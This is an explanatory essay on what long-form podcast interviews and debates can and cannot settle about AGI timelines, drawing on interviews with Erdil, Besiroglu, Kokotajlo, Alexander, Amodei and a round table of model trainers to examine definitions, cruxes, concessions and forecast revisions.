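# What long-form interview debates can and cannot settle about AGI timelines

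## What is a long-form interview debate, and what would it mean to settle one?

A long-form interview debate is a recorded conversation, usually one to three hours long, in which a host questions an expert closely or two experts argue with each other. Much of the public argument over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive takes place in these recordings, released as podcasts and videos, often with a transcript. It is hard to say how much they influence governments. In November 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of forecasts of imminent AGI, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that he believed the White House was taking its cues from "the podcast crowd". He offered this as his own impression, and he had a grievance, since he said the same hosts had refused to let him reply on air.

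Guests on these shows give dates, sometimes with a probability attached. Two such dates look easy to compare and often are not.

### Dates, events and probabilities

AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Speakers tighten or loosen that definition, so a predicted date means little until we know which version they are using. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. Someone might see a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 20% chance that it takes until after 2080. The 50% date, 2040, is that person's median. In conversation, people tend to quote only the median. But a second forecaster with the same median might see practically no chance by 2028, and the two would want quite different policies next year.

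Suppose Anna says AGI will arrive in 2032 and Ben says 2050. Anna means the year when software could do any job that a person can do from a laptop, and Ben means the year when the world economy grows by 30%. Anna may well accept that such growth will take until 2050, because people have to build the factories and power stations first. If Ben also accepts her date for the laptop jobs, they don't disagree about when either will happen.

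Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, held both of those positions at once in a conversation that Epoch AI published in 2025. His median was 10 to 15 years for AI good enough to make 30% annual growth possible, and 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such AI would lead to that growth. At 75%, growth reaches even odds only once the AI is about 67% likely to have arrived (0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5), which on his distribution happens well after his median for the AI.

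Small changes of wording have the same effect on crowds. In early 2025, the median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was October 2027. The median for a companion question, which asks about a "general" system without the "weakly", was July 2032, nearly five years later.

Forecasters deal with this by operationalisation, which means restating a vague claim so that observers can agree on whether it came true. In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, brought three forecasters together for three hours of typed discussion: Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. He asked them in what year AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. *AI Timelines*, their record of the discussion,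 gives medians of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Habryka thought the question was far from perfect, but it defined the event clearly enough that loose vocabulary could not explain the tenfold gap between the shortest and longest medians.

The next thing to look for is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question. Erdil supplied a clear one. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models in which the date of AGI depends mainly on how much computing power it needs and when that much will exist. Erdil said that if he fully accepted such a model, he would end up roughly where Cotra was, and he gave it even odds of having captured all or most of what mattered. So a good part of the gap between Cotra's 13 years and Erdil's 40 came from how much they trusted this kind of model. In the same exchange, Kokotajlo admitted that AI companies had been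 slower and clumsier than he expected, but he did not count this as the main crux between him and Cotra because it moved his date by only a few years.

### The formats

In a single-guest interview, a host questions one expert, or two who broadly agree. No opposing expert is present, so any pushback has to come from the host. For example, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is a 99-minute interview with Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board.

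Some hosts interview guests who disagree in separate episodes. Each side can lay out its whole case, and neither has to answer the other's objections unless the host raises them. Dwarkesh Patel did this in 2025 with Kokotajlo and Erdil, each of whom came with an ally.

A joint debate puts two experts who disagree in the same recording, as Patel did with the same pair in November 2026. Some joint debates have no host, such as the conversation in which Barnett and Erdil questioned each other. In others, the host is one of the two opponents and also steers the conversation.

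Participants in a written dialogue type their exchange and publish it. They can stop to think, link to a paper, or quote the exact sentence they want to dispute, and Habryka's three guests did all of these.

An adversarial collaboration is a larger, structured project in which people who disagree jointly look for the questions that divide them and forecast the answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term for experiments that rival researchers design together.

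Finally, in a forecasting survey, the organisers ask many people the same fixed question, and the respondents need not speak to each other. They often include superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accurate record on short-term questions.

Six shows come up repeatedly in arguments about AGI or stand close to them:

- The Dwarkesh Podcast is Patel's series of long interviews with researchers and executives. He has a view of his own, and The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field.
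- Epoch After Hours is Epoch AI's podcast, on which Barnett and Erdil compared their timelines.
- The 80,000 Hours Podcast comes from a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Most episodes are long interviews, though some explain a single piece of research.
- Hard Fork is a technology news show that the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton started at the New York Times. AI is one of its regular subjects.
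- Limitless is a podcast on AI and other new technology that grew out of the cryptocurrency show Bankless.
- Doom Debates is Liron Shapira's show. He argues with his guests himself, more often about whether AI will cause human extinction than about dates.

### How far apart informed people stand in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of the pace of research inside the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though they allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They also guessed that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, told listeners of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

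Several forecasters shortened their timelines within days. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors concluded on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the term to mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Erdil, by now at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had a later median, 2050, for AGI.

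The 2027 and 2050 dates are for different events, so the 23 years between them don't measure the size of the disagreement. The superhuman researcher only has to be good at AI research. The Institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its date is the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median answers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach even odds only later. The Institute also ran its survey in April and May, months before METR's report.

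The gap looks different when two people answer nearly the same question. Patel put Erdil's odds that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo's at above 50%. That is a real disagreement, but both men thought the difference was not very large and that the situation was alarming at either probability.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists events that people may be dating when they state a timeline, from the first system with some particular capability, to the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome, to the death of everyone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. People also disagree about what AI can do now. Naam, in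 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

### Five meanings of "settle"

People who ask whether a debate settled anything may mean any of five results. A debate can achieve one and fail completely at another.

1. **Establishing what each person claims.** A careful listener should be able to write down each speaker's event, date and probability in words the speaker would accept. This is harder than it sounds. Early in his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 10–20% to a software-only singularity within three years: a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of computing power. Patel's next question attached the same 10–20% to "extreme superintelligence", which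 is what the loop might produce and which might also come about some other way. One check is the ideological Turing test, in which a speaker tries to state the opponent's view so well that a listener would take the speaker for a believer. Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, has a segment of that name after more than two hours of argument.

2. **Finding the crux.** Here the speakers identify the question on which their difference hangs, and may go on disagreeing about its answer. Erdil named belief in the software-only singularity as the main thing dividing him from Kokotajlo. Whether a proposed crux is genuine can be tested by asking how far each person's number would move if the answer came out one way or the other. Habryka's three guests ended their session with estimates of that sort for a series of milestones.

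3. **Bringing the speakers to agree.** Patel had expected a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo and found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Shapira, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, reports little consensus with his guest, the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan. Agreement is easy to observe and awkward to interpret. People may converge because of an argument, or out of politeness or fatigue, and some of them agreed before they sat down.

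4. **Showing a listener who is more likely right.** Shapira leaves this to the audience, whom he invites to decide which of the two they agree with. The listener then has to judge experts on a subject that the experts know better. Changing listeners' minds is not enough for success in this sense, since a fluent guest with a bad argument can do that too. Listeners have to move towards the speaker with the better case.

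5. **Establishing what is true.** For timelines this means finding out when the event will happen, or at least what probability the evidence supports. Neither agreement nor persuasion guarantees it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better and were still too slow. A superforecaster and a typical expert could have met at the start of that period, talked for three hours, and parted in full agreement on a number that was too low. Deferring to experts as a body does not get round the problem, because 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, rates none of their forecasts as especially reliable. Some of the evidence is also out of most speakers'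 reach. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers found convincing about the cause of the speed-up, and a host cannot get it out of a guest who has never seen it.

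## What does hours of questioning bring out that a paper leaves unsaid?

Researchers choose the question their paper addresses, and they usually choose one they know how to answer. An interviewer can then ask a follow-up question. Patel does this in five ways in his interviews with AI researchers, and someone writing a paper can avoid all five without being dishonest.

The simplest thing an interviewer can draw out is a date for AGI. A careful study of how research speeds up with more computing power can leave out the year because it doesn't need one. A guest who is asked for a year has to give one or decline in front of the audience.

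Once a guest gives a date, the host can ask exactly what event it refers to. Papers usually define their terms better than speakers do, but their authors often choose a definition that suits their data, and a reader can't ask how the result would change under another.

A paper can present a trend without explaining why it should continue, but a host can also ask for the mechanism behind it. In April 2025 Patel raised one such trend with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at Epoch AI. By METR's measurements, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would put month-long or even year-long tasks within reach by 2030. Erdil answered that METR had to keep its tasks compact and self-contained to score them, whereas researchers work with vague instructions and a very large body of code. He thought the trend measured progress on a kind of task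 that is rare in real research.

Hypothetical questions make guests consider conditions they didn't choose to study. Nearly an hour into the same interview, Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027. Both guests were sceptical of that feedback loop, yet Besiroglu answered "quite high". If AGI came that soon, there would have been little time to add computing power, so software must have improved very quickly. Patel said he had been treating the date of AGI and the likelihood of the loop as independent. Someone who knew only that the guests doubted the loop would have missed how closely that doubt was tied to their late date for AGI.

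Finally, an interviewer can follow an answer to an awkward consequence, whereas in a paper the authors decide where the argument stops. Erdil said that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. Patel replied that the rest of what people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight, so Erdil had to explain why an AI that could do that wouldn't be able to do the rest. He said that by the same logic everything a person does is just moving parts of the body, and that the hard part is putting the movements together. He thought this was an important difference between him and people with shorter timelines, who in his view think jobs are much simpler than they are.

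### Erdil and Besiroglu, April 2025

Patel had invested in Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded to automate all work. Less than two minutes into the recording, he asked when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", software that could replace an employee who works from a laptop. Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu said it depended on whether the software had to do most remote tasks or literally everything. Erdil said he meant "literally everything", and for that Besiroglu took about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecast.

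This took 36 seconds, and it changes what 2045 means. AI that could do 95% of remote work would displace many office workers but still not meet Erdil's definition. Patel didn't ask when the pair expected AI to do most things, so listeners don't learn how much sooner Erdil expects that to happen.

Patel then asked why it would take so long after two years of such fast progress. Besiroglu answered with the premise behind their long timeline. He counted roughly three big capabilities that AI had unlocked over the previous ten years: playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning along with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one every three years, or about one for every thousandfold increase in the computing power developers use for training. He thought AI might still need several more, and suggested staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and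 understanding images and sound as fully as a person does.

If those three capabilities were the only ones missing and one arrived every three years, the last would arrive around 2034, eleven years before Erdil's date. The date is much later if capabilities arrive with computing power instead. Three more would take nine orders of magnitude more computing power, and Besiroglu thought perhaps three or four orders of magnitude were left before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. After that, growth in computing power has to slow, and so does the arrival of new capabilities. But someone who believes that only one capability is missing can accept all of these figures and expect AGI by about 2028. The long timeline therefore depends on how many capabilities are missing and whether they arrive with time or with computing power, neither of which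 can be read off a chart.

The count of three is also a judgement made in hindsight, and Patel challenged it on that basis. He cited former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea that today's models are already something like infant AGIs, and that developers only have to remove some artificial handicaps, such as never having been shown how an office works. Patel said that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more computing power, and that teaching it to reason had taken similarly little. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only because of years of earlier work, and that nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015. People could have made a claim like Aschenbrenner's about AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess and Go. Erdil added that researchers had tried AlphaZero's approach on mathematics and it hadn't worked very well.

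Patel asked what would change their minds. Besiroglu said he would update substantially if AI could finish a newly released video game with no guides to it in the training data, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion would not move him much, because he already gave it a 40% chance. Outsiders can check both conditions. In November 2026, Patel reported that Erdil expected AI to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027.

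The pair's other main premise came up after 24 minutes. Erdil argued that software had improved largely because there were more chips for experiments, so a company with automated researchers would soon run short of chips. As circumstantial evidence, Besiroglu said that most innovations come from the laboratories with the most chips, and that AI software began to improve faster at the same time as computing power did. Patel objected that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. Erdil said this was compatible with his view, since a badly run laboratory can waste its chips, and either chips or research effort can be in short supply.

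Patel also cited a survey in which Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would fare with one-thirtieth of their computing power. Patel said they would make a third of their usual progress, then restated this as a tenth of the computing power reducing progress by a third, which would leave them with two-thirds. Nobody on the recording corrected him, though an editor would probably have caught the discrepancy in a paper. Erdil objected that, whichever figure is right, a researcher with few chips still learns from colleagues who have many, so the survey can't show what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times fewer. Besiroglu thought the data on how far thinking can replace experiments were quite poor.

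Patel got Besiroglu and Erdil to put existing arguments together and attach a year to the result. Besiroglu said that he and his colleagues had already analysed the limits on energy and chip production and estimated how software research responds to extra effort. Erdil had given a date for nearly the same event, under a tighter definition, in Habryka's typed discussion of 2023. Both guests relied on Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Besiroglu explained it by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception and almost none to refine chess. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes the same argument to the long-timeline side of the conversation with Barnett.

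### Alexander and Kokotajlo, April 2025

Earlier the same month, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel questioned Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander on the day they released *AI 2027*, which Alexander, a blogger, had helped to write. In their scenario, AI starts to speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Patel played the sceptic in that interview, but nineteen months later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030 against sceptics.

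Patel began by asking why language models, which had read almost everything, had not connected facts from distant fields and made a discovery. Kokotajlo said that nobody had trained them to, and that such training would be very awkward to set up. Patel replied that perhaps Kokotajlo's timeline should then be longer. Kokotajlo said that the AI in the scenario masters coding before solving this problem, and the coding agents then help researchers get through everything else faster. Alexander suggested thinking of their timelines as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress taking place during 2027 and 2028.

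In the two April interviews, Erdil's forecast of 2045 was 20 years away. Going by that remark, Alexander thought more work remained than Erdil did, measured in years at the ordinary pace, although Alexander was counting up to superintelligence and Erdil only up to full automation of remote work. The two sides could agree that an enormous amount of work remained and still differ by decades, because one of them expected the pace to change.

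To test the pace, Patel asked Kokotajlo how much sooner researchers would have reached the technology of 2025 if, in 2017, they had had AI that could code better than any human. Kokotajlo guessed that better algorithms would have arrived five times as fast, because researchers could have tried out small ideas much more quickly, but that overall progress would have been only 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of computing power would have grown at its usual rate. If the two sources of progress add up, algorithms account for three-eighths of the total (0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 1 = 2.5). Patel did not question that share, though it is an important assumption.

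He accepted the fivefold figure and asked how it could turn into a thousandfold within a year. Kokotajlo described a chain of milestones. At each one, the team estimated how long the next would take at the ordinary pace, then divided by the speed-up AI was already providing. After the superhuman coder, with its multiplier of 5, comes an AI that can do all of AI research, with a multiplier of 25. At that rate, ten years of progress in algorithms takes just under five months. Kokotajlo remembered the multiplier for the next stage as between the hundreds and 1,000.

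Patel had several objections:

- **The starting odds.** The outcome was so strange, he said, that one should begin at something like a 0.01% chance and demand extreme evidence. Alexander denied that there was a neutral starting point. For nothing to happen, a trend that had run steadily for years would have to stop, and somebody would have to say why.
- **The number of researchers.** Friends at the laboratories had told Patel that only 20 to 30 people worked on the core of training a new model. If more researchers were so valuable, Google would have moved its best people onto the job. Why would a million AI copies help? Kokotajlo agreed that extra copies bring sharply diminishing returns, and said that the multiplier of 25 already allowed for this.
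- **Contact with the real world.** The AI might need data that a company can collect only by using it outside the laboratory, and this would take time. Kokotajlo thought that most of what an AI researcher has to learn about happens on the company's own servers.

The second answer brought out the most. If the number of copies adds little, something else has to produce the speed-up. Kokotajlo listed the other inputs as how fast each AI thinks, the computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the knack of choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running. Thinking speed rises from about 20 to 90 times the human rate in the scenario, but by then it hardly matters, because taste and computing power have become the constraints. Computing power can't grow very fast within a year, so a good part of the forecast depends on how quickly AI acquires taste, which is harder to measure than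 the number of copies or their speed.

Patel also asked each pair for a historical example of people rapidly increasing one input to a process while the others stayed the same. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machinery multiplied much faster than the population, but said he was thinking aloud and had not considered the question before. Erdil said that an aircraft builder who runs out of aluminium can use a worse metal and burn more fuel, but excellent generals can't make up for an army of 100 soldiers. Kokotajlo's aside lets listeners know that he had not worked out this part of his argument beforehand, which authors seldom disclose in a paper.

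Patel's remaining doubt about the speed-up was whether the AI copies could organise themselves in time. People took a very long time to invent states and joint-stock companies, and a vast number of copies that had never worked together would need something comparable within months. Alexander expected them to cooperate like ants in a colony because they would all have the same goals. Patel replied that even with shared goals, he doubted they would know how to run such an organisation. Kokotajlo asked how long he would allow, given that the scenario allows six to eight months. Patel said five years, and Kokotajlo pointed out that at 50 times human speed this would be 250 years of experience for the AI.

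The reply is weaker than it sounds. Kokotajlo had argued a few minutes earlier that very fast thinkers run short of other things. If the copies can test a new way of organising research only by running long experiments on scarce chips, 250 years of thinking will not give them 250 years of trials. Patel didn't raise this and soon moved on to what superintelligence could do in the physical world.

In the interview with Patel, Alexander explained why he and Kokotajlo expected factories to be producing a million robots a month within about a year. American car makers in the Second World War took around three years from deciding to build bombers to producing one an hour, and the two guessed that superintelligence might manage a similar conversion three times as fast if everything went right. Kokotajlo then asked Patel when a robot economy could keep going without any humans, given an army of superintelligences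 in early 2028 and a president eager to use them. Patel said he would have to work through the numbers, and offered "maybe 2040". Patel had been arguing mostly about nanobots, but Kokotajlo was happy to leave that question open because he thought AI that no longer needs people is dangerous with or without them.

Much of what the questioning brought out was already in writing. The *AI 2027* website displays the research multiplier beside the story and charts how fast the AI thinks. Alexander said that when he challenged the team during the writing, Kokotajlo nearly always answered that they had a supplement on it. Patel didn't go through the model's equations, and a critic later wrote a detailed critique of them.

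### The round table, September 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together three people who train models for a living. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill runs model training at Baseten. Patel chose them partly because their companies let them talk fairly openly.

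He opened by asking them to imagine that, contrary to their expectations, superintelligence had still not transformed the world by 2036, even without a war or a ban. What would be the most likely technical reason? Someone writing a paper in favour of fast progress can put this question in a paragraph on limitations, or leave it out.

Millidge said that AI might master everything people can turn into a benchmark or training exercise and still do poorly elsewhere, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman said he had repeatedly seen people declare a new model AGI, then begin to find it dumb after a month or so of use. Researchers may get far more code out of such a model than a person could write, but its weakest skills, such as judgement and checking its own work, keep it from making them 100 times as productive. O'Neill worried that the current recipe might be far from the best possible one,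 and that no number of AI researchers built on it could find its replacement.

Later they discussed who chooses the goals, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese news report with a partial transcript in translation. O'Neill separated research that has a clear target, which AI can pursue by trial and error, from research in which choosing the target is most of the work. Schulman's example, from OpenAI's early days, was next-word prediction. It turned out to work, although there was an intuition at the time that getting better at it would not be enough to make a model intelligent. The argument was that the interesting parts of language make up such a small share of the prediction error that noise would drown them out, so researchers should design a better objective.

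A paper reporting that a language model's method worked doesn't need to include the sensible argument, popular among experts a few years earlier, that it wouldn't. That history is directly relevant to automated research, because an AI given the objective experts preferred at the time would have worked very hard on the wrong thing.

O'Neill also described a practical obstacle to AI that keeps learning on the job. After a few hundred small rounds of training on examples, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its attempts succeed, disturbs the model much less, but for the same reason adds little new knowledge.

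The dates came in a rapid-fire round at the end. For AI that could carry out a complicated month-long project with colleagues, O'Neill said about one year if programs can easily operate the workplace software, and two if the AI has to click through a browser. Millidge said three years. Schulman expected a usable but uneven version in about one year. These dates are far earlier than Erdil's 2045, but a month-long project is also a much lower bar than "literally everything".

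They disagreed more about their own jobs. Schulman thought AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years, and Millidge agreed. O'Neill said five to ten years, because the bottleneck was his own ability to absorb results and choose the best next experiment. METR's report on Anthropic, published two months later, estimated how much faster the whole company was moving. O'Neill was giving only his own impression, but he identified the step of research that AI was not yet speeding up.

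Schulman's and O'Neill's dates also point to a disagreement about how hard AI research is to automate. Schulman said AI would beat the best human experts at all mental work on a computer in three to four years, and O'Neill said five to ten. Schulman considered AI research one of the easier jobs to automate because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thought automating it was roughly equivalent to building the superhuman expert. If Schulman is right, companies will get automated researchers first and can use them to automate everything else. On O'Neill's view, there is hardly any period when companies have the researchers but not the superhuman expert, so the feedback loop in *AI 2027* can't start.

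A reader in a hurry could miss all of this. In the opening of 张's article, the three men agree that a tenfold gain within two years was credible, but the list of predictions further down gives O'Neill's as five to ten.

This kind of testimony can also come from written reports of interviews. A month before the round table, Field (2026) wrote up interviews with 25 AI researchers on the same subject in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. Interviewing 25 people gives a better idea of how common a worry is than a discussion among three, though the three can answer each other.

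### Does the length matter?

The timings don't support the claim, often made by defenders of the format, that it takes hours to get past a guest's prepared remarks. The table's last column lists only earlier written work that the speakers mentioned or that has already come up.

| What emerged | Time into the recording | Earlier written work |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's 2045 is for "literally everything" done remotely | 2 minutes | His date for a similar event in the 2023 typed discussion |
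| One big capability per three years, or per thousandfold rise in computing power | 4 minutes | Analyses of limits on energy and chips |
| Automated researchers would run short of computing power | 24 to 27 minutes | Estimates of the returns to research effort |
| A software-only singularity is likely if AGI comes in 2027 | 57 minutes | None mentioned |
| *AI 2027* fits 50 to 70 years of progress into 2027 and 2028 | 15 to 25 minutes | The multiplier on the scenario's website |
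| Taste and computing power limit the speed-up | 25 to 50 minutes | The scenario's charts and supplements |
| The round table's technical doubts | Within 19 minutes | None mentioned |
| The round table's dates | After 88 minutes | None mentioned |

The interview with Erdil and Besiroglu lasts about three hours, and the premise behind their timeline appeared 2% of the way in. Patel and his guests finished their main argument about the *AI 2027* speed-up in the first 50 minutes, with more than an hour and three-quarters left. The premises that came out earliest also had the most written work behind them, so a diligent reader could have found much of this without listening.

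The best argument for a long recording is Patel's question at 57 minutes about what would follow from AGI in 2027. He could ask it, and Besiroglu could answer in two sentences that everyone understood, because the three of them had just spent about twelve minutes on whether research depends on computing power. By contrast, the round table's dates came late only because Patel saved them for the end.

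Patel had also done much of his questioning before the recordings. He had discussed METR's measurements privately with Erdil and Besiroglu and had written a blog post with them. He told Alexander and Kokotajlo that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times in their conversations before the interview. A host who had not spoken to the guests beforehand might well have needed the full three hours for those earlier questions.

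## What does it show when a guest gives way on a point?

Guests on these shows sometimes give up, narrow or weaken an earlier claim under questioning. Not every concession should count against the guest, because guests make four different kinds, and only one is a change of mind about AI.

The mildest concession is a change of wording. When Erdil told Patel that his 2045 date was for software that could do "literally everything" remotely, he gave nothing up, and listeners learned what he had been forecasting. Narrowing a claim this way is evidence about what the claim means. It deserves more suspicion after the forecast date has passed, because by then the guest knows which reading came true.

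A guest may also admit to not knowing something, as Kokotajlo did when he said he was thinking aloud about historical parallels. This should lower a listener's confidence in the forecast only as far as the forecast depends on what the guest has not worked out.

A guest directly reports a change of belief only by revising a probability. Listeners need the old probability, the new one and the reason for the change. If the guest never gave an earlier probability, nobody can tell a revision from a first guess.

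Finally, guests may admit that their conduct does not fit their forecast. For example, a guest might expect AGI in three years but have just begun a ten-year training program. The mismatch is evidence about how firmly the guest holds the forecast, but not about when AGI will arrive. Habit, caution or lack of money could also explain it.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In February 2026, Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, questioned the chief executive of Anthropic about a forecast whose deadline had passed. By Amodei's own account, he had said eight or nine months earlier that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He now said that this had happened, "at least at some places", and named Anthropic and many people who used its models. He also said that people had repeatedly misunderstood him. They thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software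 engineers, whereas the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". He set out a series of milestones, each well beyond the one before:

- AI writes 90% of the code.
- AI writes all of it.
- AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all the tasks that engineers do today.
- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expected even the last of these to happen. He gave the list in response to Patel, who had asked what metric he was using. Patel pointed out that if you count lines, you could say that compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, already write all software.

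The list in Amodei's answer is a fair clarification, because his forecast was about lines of code, not mass unemployment. The phrase "at least at some places" is harder to defend, because the forecast as he restated it had no such limit. It is much easier to be right about some companies than about code in general, especially if one of them makes the AI. Outsiders can at least compare his claim about Anthropic with whatever share the company publishes.

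Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called the prediction "still clearly wrong", largely because Amodei had overestimated how quickly people would adopt the tools. He also thought it less wrong than the forecasts of people who had expected little from AI coding, and he gave Amodei some credit for honesty. Someone who privately expects six months when everyone else says five years can say two years and still look very clever when it happens. Mowshowitz thought only someone committed to saying what he believes would have named three to six months.

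Amodei may have missed his deadline and still understood AI coding better than his critics did. Checking this would require the critics' numbers too, but many of them never gave any.

Patel also conceded a point. Three years earlier, Amodei had told him to expect systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel said Amodei had been right, but that he felt dissatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Neither had made that part of the forecast at the time. Mowshowitz thought Patel had conceded too much, since he himself finds it very easy to tell the AI from the person, even if an hour with the AI is at least as good as one with the person on most topics.

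Later Patel asked for evidence that coding tools make anyone more productive. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei called the benefit inside Anthropic "really unambiguous". When Patel asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't gained a lasting lead, Amodei put the overall speed-up at perhaps 15 to 20%, against 5% six months before. Amodei sells these tools, so a figure this modest runs against his interests, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Mowshowitz still didn't believe it, partly because his own work had sped up by more than 500%. An admission against the speaker's interests is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence that the claim is correct. Amodei and Mowshowitz may also have been measuring different things. One person can code several times faster while the whole company speeds up by a fifth, if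 coding is only one of the steps that take time.

### Which of his probabilities moved?

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in intellect, can use any interface a person uses for digital work, and can interact with the physical world. Patel asked why he thought this was one year away rather than ten.

Amodei began with the weaker claim and gave it a 90% chance of coming true within ten years. He attributed about 5% of the remaining probability to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another 5% to his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In 2019, when he first saw that larger models kept improving, he had put the odds at 50/50. This change in his estimate is documented, but it took seven years and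 Patel's questions did not cause it.

About half an hour later, Patel asked when AI would be as good as a video editor who had spent six months learning his preferences. Amodei tied this to the country of geniuses and said he had a strong view, "99%, 95%", that it would all happen within ten years. His stated doubt had fallen from 10% to between 1% and 5%, although he had said earlier that it was hard to go much above 90% and Patel had spent much of the interval giving him reasons for doubt. Neither man remarked on this. Figures like these, spoken on the spot, probably mean little more than "almost certainly", so it would be a mistake to treat the difference as a change of mind.

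Amodei was just as loose about the near date, giving at least two that a listener could hold him to. He recalled that his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had expected the geniuses in 2026, maybe 2027, and said this was still his hunch, give or take a year or two. But in the answer about the video editor, his hunch was 50/50 for "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years, which runs to early 2029.

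Amodei also admitted that he couldn't fully explain why models train on trillions of words when people learn from far fewer. This admission could matter more than any of these numbers. He called the difference a genuine puzzle but guessed that it probably didn't matter, and he kept his forecast. He tentatively suggested that training a model lies somewhere between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. Someone who thinks that inefficient learning is the main obstacle to AGI will find this alarming. Amodei replied that similar supposed barriers had disappeared before as models grew. Patel returned to learning on the job several times, but he didn't ask what discovery would convince Amodei that the puzzle did matter.

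### Anthropic's spending as a test of belief

Patel then compared the forecast with Anthropic's purchases of computing power. He argued that if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within one to three years, Amodei should want the biggest data centre he could get, because such workers would be worth trillions of dollars. But two months earlier, Amodei had stressed in another interview that Anthropic bought computing power more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought this caution made sense for someone with a more moderate timeline.

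Amodei defended himself by saying he was fairly sure when the technology would arrive but much less sure how soon afterwards customers would pay for it. That might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Corporate customers have to test the software for security, get their lawyers' approval and persuade their own managers. Meanwhile, an AI company must commit to data centres a year or two before it uses them.

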